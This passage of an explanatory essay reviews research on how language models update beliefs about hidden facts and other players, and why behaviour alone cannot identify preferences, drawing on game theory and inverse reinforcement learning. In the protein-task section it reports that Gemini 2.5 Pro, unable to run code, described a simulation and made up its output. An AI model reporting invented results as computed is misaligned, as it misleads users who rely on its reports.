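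The coefficient also does not test the prior, because the subtraction on the left removes it. Two models with priors of 0.2 and 0.9 can both score a perfect 1. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of a piece of text may be a poor proxy for a belief that guides action. The models they tested had no further training as assistants, and none had more than about 15 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

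In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (2026), Chacha Chen and colleagues compared probabilities that models state directly. As Filbry and colleagues describe the method, Chen's team asked a model for its priors and likelihoods over four fixed hypotheses, multiplied them, and measured how far the model's stated posterior was from the result. This sort of comparison needs no outside standard of the correct answer, so it suits questions about a stranger's motives, where no such standard exists.

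Filbry and colleagues tested belief updating in two settings. In a game of twenty questions, the model had to identify an animal. It listed the animals it considered possible and answered questions about them, such as whether a given animal swims. A program compared its probabilities for the animals with those its answers implied. In the second setting, an invented science of proteins, the prompt gave a prior over eight kinds of protein and exact statistical descriptions of their properties. The model had to identify a sample using the results of up to six experiments.

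Reasoning corrected Gemma-4-31B's answer in a smaller example with four kinds of protein, all equally likely at first. One experiment gave a reading of about −1.47, which is about 29 times as likely from the protein called Xylocorein as from the one called Nebulase, and practically impossible from the other two. The correct posterior is therefore 0.967 for Xylocorein and 0.033 for Nebulase. Without reasoning, the model answered 0.643 and 0.357, which ranks the two proteins correctly but gives Nebulase far too much probability. When it could reason before answering, it wrote out the formula for each protein, did the arithmetic and got the correct values.

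The full tests showed the same pattern. Without reasoning, all five models that Filbry and colleagues tested this way updated poorly in both settings. On average, they gave the true answer a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian would. Reasoning made the posteriors in the protein task nearly exact and kept Gemma-4-31B mostly consistent over ten questions about animals. The remaining errors in the protein task were arithmetic slips or calculations the model ran out of room to finish.

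In a harder version of the protein task, no formula gives the posterior, and the usual method is to simulate many random samples. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed this method without any hint. When it could not run code, it described the simulation anyway and made up the output. The table shows its answers for one case from Filbry and colleagues, with and without code execution.

| Protein | Correct posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning and code |
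|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Glycorectin | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Luminase | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.27 |

When Gemini could use code, it wrote a correct simulation and did about as well as the ideal Bayesian over the whole test. When Filbry and colleagues told it to reason without simulating, it gave Luminase and Somatoplexin a probability of exactly zero. No later experiment could raise that probability, just as no evidence can correct a prior that gives zero probability to the rival's actual strategy.

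So current models can apply Bayes' rule very well under good conditions. But the protein prompts contained the prior and the likelihoods, and in twenty questions the procedure gave every listed animal the same initial weight. Neither test shows what prior a model would bring to a problem on its own. A real buyer isn't told the 0.6 probability of the low type or the one-in-four chance of a bluff. A model that has to supply both numbers may calculate perfectly from them but would have supplied different ones in another conversation.

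### Decoding beliefs about other players

Proteins also have no strategies. Sobotka and colleagues tested beliefs about other players, using three games:

- In repeated matrix games, two players each choose A or B in every round. The payoffs and past actions are public, but the opponent's strategy is hidden.
- In a larger version of Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker, three players each hold one card from a deck of twenty and bet for up to three rounds.
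- In The Chameleon, all the players except one know a secret word. Each gives a one-word clue, and the others then try to identify the player who was bluffing.

The researchers tested three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B). For each hidden fact, they compared the model's answer when asked directly with the answer a linear probe decoded from its activations just before its move. The decoded answer was more accurate in four of five comparisons, including those for the opponent's strategy and card. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which they couldn't train an ordinary probe and had to use a cruder method.

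Sobotka and colleagues then made the opponent's type harder to infer. In the simplest setting, the prompt gave a strategy for each of two types, and the model had to infer from past play which type it faced. In one prompt, the first type played A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. Probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the probabilities above, even a perfect Bayesian would be right only about 85% of the time after eight rounds, because either type can play atypically for that long.

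In the next setting, each type had one strategy for "red" rounds and another for "blue" ones, and accuracy fell below 65%. In the third setting, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model had to work out how each type would play in equilibrium and compare that with the opponent's actions. Accuracy fell further or stayed about the same, and was sometimes close to chance. This setting is the closest of the three to Harsanyi's original problem, in which private information concerns what a player wants.

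Part of the decline probably comes from the task itself. In one of the payoff prompts, the first type plays A about 51% of the time in equilibrium and the second type plays it 70% of the time, so the types are harder to tell apart than when the rates are 28% and 63%. After eight rounds, even a perfect reasoner would identify the type correctly only about 72% of the time. Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge that the settings differ in more than the number of reasoning steps. But they also found that a more flexible, non-linear probe lost accuracy in the same way, so the decline isn't just a limitation of linear probes.

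Sobotka and colleagues also measured how updating changed over the course of a game by applying the Bayesian coherence coefficient to the decoded beliefs. In the matrix games, updates began at about the right size, but by round 10 the coefficient was below half of its initial value and the updates were too small. In poker and The Chameleon, the coefficient had halved by the third turn. The models also kept track of history unevenly. In Llama's activations, the opponent's first and latest actions were the easiest to decode and those in the middle the hardest. An opponent could exploit this by cooperating early, cheating in the middle and cooperating again towards the end.

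### When decoded, stated and acted-on beliefs differ

Sobotka and colleagues decoded what a model seemed to believe about its opponent's strategy, then calculated the expected payoff of the best reply to that belief. In about 95% of 1,000 matrix games, this payoff was higher than that of the model's own play. For Llama, the best reply to the decoded belief achieved 96% of the improvement that perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy would have allowed. Llama's own play got only about a third of the way from random choice to the best possible play. The best reply to a model's stated belief would also have earned more than its own play did.

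The 95% figure overstates how often a model had a belief about its opponent and failed to use it. Sobotka and colleagues drew the payoffs at random, so in about half of the games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In their sample prompt, for example, B yields 9.6 instead of 4.2 if the opponent plays A, and 7.9 instead of 4.4 if the opponent plays B, so choosing B requires no belief about the opponent. If the models fell short in 95% of games, then in at least about 45% of all games they fell short even though the opponent's strategy didn't matter.

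A more basic cause of some of the shortfall is Llama's bias toward the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best reply to the decoded belief, but it gave B a much lower probability when B was the best reply. The bias toward A remained when Sobotka and colleagues listed B first. An observer who inferred Llama's beliefs from its choices would therefore mistake this bias for a belief about the opponent.

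Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the decoded belief influences the model's choices by changing it directly. They added the activation pattern that the probe associated with a particular opponent strategy to the model's activations as it chose. They then checked whether its choices moved towards those it made against an opponent who really had that strategy. In the matrix games, this happened in around 70% of trials, where chance would give 50%. For gpt-oss in poker, the result was no better than chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt had a much stronger effect on choices but did not reliably raise payoffs.

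So a probe can find information that the model hardly uses. The effect may also be weak because the model acts on a richer representation and the probe captures only part of it. Sobotka and colleagues reply that the accurate information would still be available at the moment of choice and still go unused. This is a fair defence of their claim about performance, but it doesn't settle which belief is the model's own, since on this explanation the probe has not found the belief that guides the model's choices.

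The models also played well in a setting where probes could barely identify the opponent's type. Types in that setting differed by their payoffs, and Sobotka and colleagues found that Llama chose the best reply to the opponent's true type 94% of the time and Qwen 86%, better than in the easier settings. The models may have responded directly to the opponent's past actions without working out a type. A buyer can likewise learn from a seller's haggling how far to push without forming an opinion about his costs. Good play against an opponent is therefore weak evidence that a model has a distribution over the opponent's private information.

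Suppose a probe decodes a credence of 0.27 that the seller is the low type, the model states 0.5 when asked, and it offers 40, which makes sense only for a credence above one half. Predicting the next offer requires the credence that fits the offers, whereas the decoded credence is the one to use for judging what the model could work out about the seller. The seller has only the offers and whatever the model tells him. In game theory a single distribution serves all these purposes, but there may be no such distribution for the models in these experiments.

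The gap is smaller in newer and more capable models. Sobotka and colleagues could not decode the activations of GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they compared these models' statements with their actions. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered, stated more accurate beliefs in almost every test and mostly lost the preference for particular letters. They also identified types better with red and blue rounds than without them, apparently because they could use the extra evidence. Their updating still got worse over a long game, but more slowly.

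GPT-5.4 mini answered without such reasoning. Acting on its stated belief would have raised its expected payoff in only 8.5% of trials in games with two actions, but in 28.1% of trials in games with three. The gap between its stated beliefs and its actions had therefore closed only in the simplest games.

Written reasoning may help because the model can use the belief it states in the rest of its calculation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its view of the opponent's strategy before choosing. A belief stated this way is a step toward the action rather than an answer to a separate question. That makes it a better candidate for what the model believes, provided that the action depends on what the model wrote.

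### Inferring a negotiator's type

In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in a setting much like the buyer's. Each model negotiated a price for up to ten rounds with a simulated opponent from TERMS-Bench. The opponent's hidden type consisted of its reservation price, its urgency, and its stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). A fixed program made all the opponent's decisions, and another language model put its messages into words, so Zhang and colleagues knew exactly how each type would behave. In every round, the model under test also reported its belief about the opponent's type.

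The table gives results for six of the models. Belief error is the average of the errors for the three parts of the type, and lower is better. The last column is the share of the available gain that the model captured when a deal was possible.

| Model | Belief error | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.212 | 0.60 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.218 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.222 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.228 | 0.61 |
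| GPT-4o-mini | 0.251 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.271 | 0.64 |

Identifying the opponent's type and profiting from it were quite separate skills. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs of the 13 models but captured only a middling share of the gain. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported less accurate beliefs than GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, but captured more than three times as much of the gain. Either Gemini negotiated well without accurate beliefs about the opponent's type, or it acted on different beliefs from the ones it reported.

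The average error in the reported beliefs also stayed flat or rose over the ten rounds for every frontier model, mainly because of mistakes about the opponent's stance. A Bayesian with a correct prior would expect its squared error to fall or stay the same as evidence came in. However, comparing rounds may make the models look slightly worse than they are, because negotiations that end early presumably drop out of the later averages, and those that remain may be harder to read.

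Zhang and colleagues next removed the need for inference by giving some of the models the exact Bayesian posterior in every round. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, this closed 18% of the gap between each model's normal result and that of a calculated reference strategy. It closed only 1% of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 and made GPT-4o-mini's results slightly worse. When they then revealed the opponent's actual type, Claude Opus 4.7 did better than the reference strategy and Grok 4.20 about matched it, but GPT-4o-mini still gained almost nothing.

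Part of this difference is unavoidable, because even a correct posterior leaves the type uncertain, and knowing the type is more useful. But the difference also fits the idea that the stronger models can use a fact more easily than a probability. A buyer who knows the seller's reservation price can offer it, while a buyer who has only a probability must compare expected gains, and do so again as the negotiation develops.

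All 13 models captured a smaller share of the gain, by between 1 and 6 percentage points, when the simulated opponents' messages reflected their stance than when the messages gave few signs of it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models' reactions to tone, as they conceded too much to a friendly opponent and played erratically under pressure. A Bayesian can ignore a message, so an informative message should never lower her expected gain in a negotiation with a fixed opponent like this one.

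Developers can also try to train models to update better. Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2026), cited by Filbry and colleagues, fine-tuned language models to make Bayesian updates over a series of interactions, including when learning what a user prefers. A user's preferences are private information, like a seller's reservation price, but a user usually wants the model to infer them correctly, whereas a seller may gain if the buyer misjudges the reservation price.

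## Why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

Many of the errors in these tests came from failing to use available evidence. A perfect Bayesian would not make those errors, but she may still learn very little about another agent's preferences from the evidence, even when the agent isn't trying to hide anything.

A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine it. Suppose a dealer sells machines and never accepts less than 70. A replacement costs him 50, and he values the trouble of arranging a sale at 20. Someone who watches a thousand of his sales can work out the total of 70, so the total is identifiable. The split between the two costs isn't, because a dealer who pays 30 for a replacement and values the trouble at 40 would make all the same decisions. The split makes no difference to the next buyer if she buys on the same terms. But if she offers to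 arrange the sale herself, the first dealer will go down to 50 and the second to 30.

Preferences raise the same problem on a larger scale. A choice depends on what an agent wants, what it believes and how it decides, but an observer sees only the choice. A seller who turns down 75 for his machine may value it at 80, may value it at 70 but expect a better offer tomorrow, or may habitually refuse first offers. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work, but an observer who assumes that she overvalues short-term pleasures might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night.

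### Planners and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour. Most methods assume that the agent is rational, perhaps with some random errors. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what happens without that assumption.

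An agent can be described by three objects. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each action in each situation and represents what the agent wants. A policy $\pi$ specifies what the agent does in each situation. A planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, so that $p(R)=\pi$, and it contains all of the agent's rationality, mistakes and biases. The observer already knows the whole policy, so more observation can't help her. She has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

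A policy cannot be split uniquely into a planner and a reward function. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the same policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a no-free-lunch result, a common name for proofs that no method of inference works without assumptions.

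Take a seller who declines an offer of 60 and accepts an offer of 80. At least three simple decompositions fit him perfectly:

| Decomposition | Reward for what he does | Reward for the alternative | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 | 0 | Choose the action with the highest reward |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Choose the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Decline 60 and accept 80, whatever the rewards |

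If the first row is right, a friend who wanted to help this seller should leave him alone. If the second is right, she should stop him every time. If the third is right, nothing she does matters to him. None of the rows gives the ordinary explanation, that he wants money and the machine is worth about 70 to him.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Their argument has three steps:

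1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can get the policy by applying one to the other. A pair that fits therefore can't be much simpler than the policy itself, so $K(p,R)\ge K(\pi)-c$ for some small number $c$.
2. Each pair in the table takes only a few more lines of code than the policy. The indifferent planner, for example, is the policy plus an instruction to ignore the rewards. So these pairs have a complexity of at most $K(\pi)+c$, which makes them about as simple as any pair can be.
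3. A pair that people would accept as a fair account of someone contains information that the policy does not. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number affect what people will pay for goods, and seem to affect it more for chocolate than for wine. A fair account has to say how much of each price is bias and how much is preference. People disagree about such questions, and the same person may answer them differently on different days.

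The third step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture with informal arguments. But another of their results doesn't depend on it. If we take the fairest possible account of a person, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse the signs back before it starts, the new pair of planner and rewards produces the same behaviour and is about two minus signs longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

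Complexity also depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the fair account could be the shortest. The argument assumes a language in which simple operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still doesn't make the fair account the simplest.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions she can't get from observation alone, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions. People often agree when they judge one another's preferences, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

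The result is less of a problem for someone who only wants to predict the seller. All the decompositions imply the same policy, so a buyer who knew the whole policy could deal with him perfectly without knowing what he wants. But real buyers see only a few of his decisions and have to extrapolate. The ordinary explanation implies that he would accept 90, while the indifferent planner in the table gives no basis for predicting whether he would.

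### What remains unknown about a rational agent

Some ambiguity remains even if the observer knows that the agent is rational. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a reward function giving every action the same reward fits any behaviour, since all actions are then equally good.

An agent that makes random errors reveals more than a perfect one, provided that its errors follow a known pattern. In the standard model, the agent chooses action $a$ in situation $s$ with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$, where $Q$ is the total value of the action and $\lambda$ is the amount of noise. Then

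$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)}=\frac{Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')}{\lambda}.$$

If the seller accepts 80 nine times in ten, accepting must be worth log 9 ≈ 2.2 more units of noise to him than declining. But $Q$ is the immediate reward plus the value of whatever the action leads to later, and his behaviour doesn't separate the two. Cao and colleagues count how many degrees of freedom this leaves in the rewards. With 10 situations and 3 actions, there are 30 unknown rewards, but behaviour supplies only 20 independent numbers because the probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so 10 degrees of freedom remain.

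Rawat and Rust (2026) give an extreme case in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the reward for each action is set to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it, the rewards always reproduce the agent's behaviour perfectly. They describe an agent who likes doing whatever he usually does. Better statistics would not help, because no method can distinguish between rewards that give the data the same distribution (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026).

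This count assumes that the observer already knows the agent's beliefs and how much it discounts the future. If she doesn't, behaviour leaves even more undetermined. Economists often fill the gap by assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, but an observer who is trying to find out what an agent believes can't assume that. If she already knows what the agent wants, she can sometimes infer its beliefs about its opponents from its behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players that took the reward as known, 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could then infer from the players' serves how each player thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning.

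### Which ambiguities matter in new situations

Adding the same amount to every reward is harmless, because it changes no choice in any ongoing environment. A less obvious case is potential shaping, which adds a bonus on entering a situation and takes it back, with interest, on leaving:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Here $s'$ is the situation that follows, $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each situation, and $\gamma$ is the agent's discount factor. Over time the bonuses cancel, except for an amount that depends only on the agent's starting situation. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this shaping therefore leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment.

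Other ambiguities start to matter when the odds change. Suppose half of a seller's credit customers pay promptly and half pay late, and his choices show that a credit sale is worth 60 to him. Prompt and late payment might each be worth 60, or prompt payment might be worth 100 and late payment 20. If he moves to a town where nine customers in ten pay late, a credit sale is still worth 60 in the first case, but only 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 in the second. If he can also sell for 40 in cash, we should expect him to choose credit in the first case and cash in the second.

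*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) considers rewards that may depend on an action's outcome. It proves that a reward function can fit behaviour in the original environment perfectly and still give an action any value in a new environment where the odds of its outcomes are different. This ambiguity does no harm if the observer only wants to find the best policy in the original environment.

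*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem to an agent's beliefs about the world, which its behaviour also only partly determines. The paper works out the set of actions the agent might take, given everything consistent with its behaviour, and this set is sometimes small. Rawat and Rust cite results showing that some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the behaviour, so an observer can check whether the ambiguity affects the prediction she needs.

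### More data, or more assumptions

Observing the agent in several environments can remove much of the ambiguity. If the seller's choices in the new town show that a credit sale is worth 28 to him there, the two towns give two equations with one solution, 100 for prompt payment and 20 for late. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that two sufficiently different environments determine a noisily rational agent's rewards up to a constant. In practice, measurement errors matter more when the environments are similar. If 51% of customers in the second town paid late instead of 90%, a credit sale there would be worth 59.2, and an error of 0.4 in measuring that value would change the estimated gap between prompt and late payment by 40.

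The theorem also assumes that the agent has the same preferences in both environments and that we know how it makes decisions. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because an indifferent planner can produce any behaviour in any number of environments.

The usual remedy for that problem is to assume that the agent is roughly rational, but this assumption may be slightly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that an arbitrarily small error in the model of how a person decides can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof uses a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely in practice. They also prove that if behaviour responds smoothly enough to rewards, the expected error in the inferred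 reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Small errors in the model did little harm in their experiments, including one based on human players.

Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which seldom exists, and measure error by the distance between reward functions. Doubling every reward produces a distant reward function without changing any choice, while two reward functions with very small values can be close together and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead compare how reward functions rank policies, and find that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that tolerance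 for error also depends on the model, since the assumption of perfect rationality tolerates none, while the assumption of random mistakes tolerates many kinds.

An observer can also be wrong about which options the agent had. If she thinks the seller turned down an offer of 90 that he never received, his acceptance of 75 looks like a preference for less money. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that, in the most extreme case, such a mistake shifts the inference towards the opposite of the true reward.

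Shah and colleagues tried to learn an agent's biases from data instead of assuming them. They simulated agents that moved around small grid worlds with various biases, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, and trained a neural network to imitate how the agents planned. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they still needed assumptions. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the agent is close to rational or that the observer knows its rewards in some tasks.

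Each inferred reward's score is the share of the maximum true reward that someone could earn by acting on it. Assuming perfect rationality gave 67% on average, assuming random errors gave 80%, and learning the biases gave 86% to 90%. But the neural network planned imprecisely. For a perfectly rational agent, it scored about 87%, while an exact model of rational planning scored 98%. The exact model scored only 9% when the agent made random errors.

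The network had first been trained to plan like a rational agent, which built in the assumption that the agents were nearly rational. Without that step, the score fell to 3%, and the network learned almost nothing about what the agents wanted. Yet it predicted their moves in new grid worlds better than before. For the perfectly rational agent, for example, its accuracy rose from 64% to 72%.

### What agents say and how they work

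An agent's statements about what it wants are also behaviour, so its policy already includes them, and a planner that explains its other actions can explain them too. The statements help only if the observer assumes that the agent is sincere and knows its own mind. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's reports of their own values change with details as small as the order of the questions.

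Knowing how an agent works is a more promising way to infer its preferences than observing its behaviour alone. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one possible hand beats hers, but Bob is betting as if he has it, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have inferred from his confidence that she will. The two explanations give her opposite preferences and beliefs but lead to the same action. If Alice is a program, an observer can check whether it estimates its chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. That works only if the observer is right about what the program's variables represent, which is much harder to establish for a brain or a neural network.

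Knowing how an agent came about can also mislead. One could infer people's goals by assuming that their biases are efficient shortcuts for the environment in which they evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this equates human goals with evolution's, which is certainly wrong. A developer who assumes that a model's goal is its training reward makes a similarly unjustified inference.

Researchers have begun to infer rewards from language models. *IR³* (2026) compares a model that has gone through training on human feedback with a baseline version. Given one response from the trained model and several from the baseline, a second network learns to pick out the trained model's response, and its scores serve as the inferred reward. The method assumes that training multiplied the probability of each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward:

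$$R(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{baseline}}(y\mid x)}+\log Z(x).$$

If training made a negotiating model three times as likely to bluff and left the probability of an honest reply unchanged, bluffing gets log 3 ≈ 1.1 more reward than honesty. The term $Z(x)$ cancels out of this comparison because it is the same for every response to a prompt. It can differ between prompts, so the method can't determine whether the model gets more reward in one negotiation than in another.

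*IR³* notes that several reward functions can produce the same policy. *Learning from Failures* (2025) finds the same problem in earlier attempts on language models, and uses failures to rule out some of the candidate reward functions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) identifies a more basic limit, which is that the standard noisy model fits any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. Once the researcher has chosen a convention to settle the ambiguity, the calculation therefore always produces a definite reward. That reward may not be the agent's own if the agent doesn't decide in the way the model assumes.

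### Equivalent hypotheses keep their odds

Under Bayes' rule, data change the odds between two hypotheses only if the data are more probable under one than the other. If both hypotheses give all possible data the same probability, the odds stay where the prior put them, however much data comes in. Clifton, in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, applied this to agents that model one another, and warned that an agent whose prior favours the wrong hypothesis will keep acting on that hypothesis.

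Suppose two buyers watch the dealer who never accepts less than 70. The first starts with a credence of 0.45 that his costs are 50 for a replacement and 20 for arranging the sale, 0.05 that they are 30 and 40, and 0.5 that they add up to something else. The second buyer gives 0.05 to the first split, 0.45 to the second, and 0.5 to other totals. After enough sales, both rule out the other totals. The first buyer's credences in the two splits double to 0.9 and 0.1, so her odds are still nine to one, and the second buyer's are still one to nine. Because both splits add up to 70, the buyers agree about everything the dealer will do under the old conditions.

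Then each buyer offers to arrange the sale herself. The machine is worth 100 to both. The first buyer thinks the dealer would accept 30 with probability 0.1, so her expected gain is 0.1 × 70 = 7 from offering 30 and 50 from offering 50. She offers 50. The second buyer puts that probability at 0.9, so her expected gain from offering 30 is 0.9 × 70 = 63, and she offers 30. If a replacement costs the dealer 50, he turns the second buyer down, even though she saw as many of his sales as the first buyer did and made no mistake in learning from them.

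An agent with limited data has the same trouble with hypotheses that are only nearly equivalent. If one implies that the dealer accepts a certain offer 50% of the time and the other implies 51%, an agent that starts with odds of nine to one against the true hypothesis needs about 11,000 such offers, on average, to reach even odds.

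## Why strategic agents are harder still to read

The dealer who never accepts less than 70 was not trying to influence anyone. Suppose another dealer's costs total only 60, and he learns that a buyer is studying his sales before she makes him an offer. He has a reason to turn down 65, because refusing makes him look like a dealer who needs 70. His behaviour may no longer reveal even the total of his costs.

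Clifton points out that agents sometimes act to hide their private information, and that an observer of a strategic agent has more hypotheses to consider. How much the buyer should infer from a refusal depends on how the dealer expects her to interpret it. He gains by bluffing if he expects her to take refusals at face value, but may as well accept if he expects her to discount them. She therefore needs a model of his model of her, and each further level adds hypotheses that may fit the same sales record. With three or more agents, each also has to model what the others think of one another.

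### Pooling and separating

In the negotiation over the machine, both types of seller ended up listing at 90, so the buyer learned nothing from the listing. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium, in which every type takes the same action and the observer's posterior equals her prior. In a separating equilibrium, each type takes a different action, so the observer learns the type exactly.

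Listing at 90 costs a low-type seller nothing, so he can always copy a high type. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed how a costly action can separate types. Suppose a worker is worth either 1 or 2 to an employer, who can't tell which before hiring. Reaching education level $y$ costs the less productive worker $y$ and the more productive one $y/2$, and it doesn't change what either is worth. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached some level $y^*$ and 1 to everyone else. The types separate if studying doesn't pay for the less productive worker but does for the other:

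$$2-y^*<1\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2-\frac{y^*}{2}>1.$$

Both conditions hold if $y^*$ is between 1 and 2. At 1.5, for example, either worker would keep 1 by not studying, while studying would leave the less productive worker with 0.5 and the more productive worker with 1.25. Every hire then confirms the employer's belief about education. This works only because studying costs the more productive worker less. If it cost both of them $y$, no $y^*$ could meet both conditions, since one would require it to be above 1 and the other below 1.

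The same workers and employer can also end up in a pooling equilibrium. If the employer thinks education doesn't indicate productivity, he pays everyone the average productivity, so nobody studies and he never sees evidence against his view. When half the workers are of each type, the average is 1.5, which is more than productive workers keep when they have to get an education to show their productivity. An applicant with no education is certainly worth 1 in the separating equilibrium, but is as likely to be worth 2 as 1 in the pooling equilibrium. So even an observer who knows every type's costs and payoffs can't interpret what an applicant does without knowing which equilibrium the market is in.

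An observer can sometimes infer an agent's private information even when the agent distorts its behaviour to mislead. A monopolist may set its price below the level that maximises its current profit to convince potential competitors that its costs are low. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Limit Pricing and Entry under Incomplete Information*, found that this can happen in equilibrium when costs are private, but that competitors may then enter less often, just as often or more often than if they had known the costs. If firms with different costs charge different prices, a competitor who understands the pricing can work out the costs exactly. An observer who assumed that the firm was maximising its current profit would underestimate them.

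### Reputation

Agents who will meet more observers later have another reason to pool. The economist Reinhard Selten imagined a chain store that has a monopoly in many towns and faces one potential competitor in each, one town at a time. Fighting a competitor who enters costs the chain 1, and giving way costs it nothing. If the competitor stays out, the chain earns more than 1.

In the last town, the chain has no later competitors to scare off, so it will give way. The last competitor knows this and will enter whatever happened before, so fighting in the second-last town is pointless too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain has no reason to fight even in the first, although fighting the first few competitors to scare off the rest seems the obvious strategy.

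Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a tiny doubt about the chain's payoffs reverses this conclusion. Suppose the competitors assign a probability of 0.001 to the chain being strong, meaning that it enjoys fighting, and each competitor gains 0.5 by entering if the chain gives way and loses 0.5 if it fights. Entering makes sense only if the chain is at least 50% likely to give way. If it fights, Bayes' rule at least doubles the credence that it is strong. A credence of 0.001 can't double ten times without exceeding 1, so only a few competitors can have good reason to enter. With a hundred towns, the first ninety competitors stay out, because even a weak chain would certainly fight them to protect its reputation.

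In those ninety towns nobody learns which type the chain is, because nobody enters and both types would have fought. If the competitors had started with a credence of exactly zero, they would all have entered. The outcome depends on a difference of one in a thousand between priors, and no evidence bears on that difference while everyone stays out.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result with a different doubt. In their model, a firm always loses by fighting, but its competitors think it might be following a simple rule, such as always fighting. However small that doubt is, the chance that fighting deters entry stays above some fixed level. They define a reputation as the beliefs others hold about a player's unknown characteristics. In the early twentieth century, shipping lines used "fighting ships" to undercut new rivals, and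 Milgrom and Roberts say it is hard to tell whether this was meant to deter future rivals.

The doubt can instead be about what the other competitors know. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that every competitor may know the chain is weak, as long as each is unsure whether the others know it.

A weak chain won't fight to protect its reputation if it cares too little about future profits. If an unchallenged town is worth 2 to the chain and it values the next town's profits at less than a third of this one's, a weak chain gives way to the first competitor and reveals that it is weak. The reputation result also depends on an assumption about beliefs that a prior over types doesn't supply. If competitors are certain that both types will give way and the chain then fights, applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero, so the rule doesn't determine their new beliefs. Kreps and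 Wilson assume that competitors never treat fighting as a sign of weakness. Without that assumption, there are equilibria in which even a strong chain gives way.

### Resolve before a war

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) asks why rational governments ever fight, given that war is destructive and some settlement would leave both sides better off. A version of Fearon's model with round numbers shows one reason. Two states are dividing 100, and each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war. State A would suffer 20 in damage, so fighting is worth 30 to A. State B would suffer either 10 or 40, and only B knows which, so fighting is worth either 40 or 10 to B.

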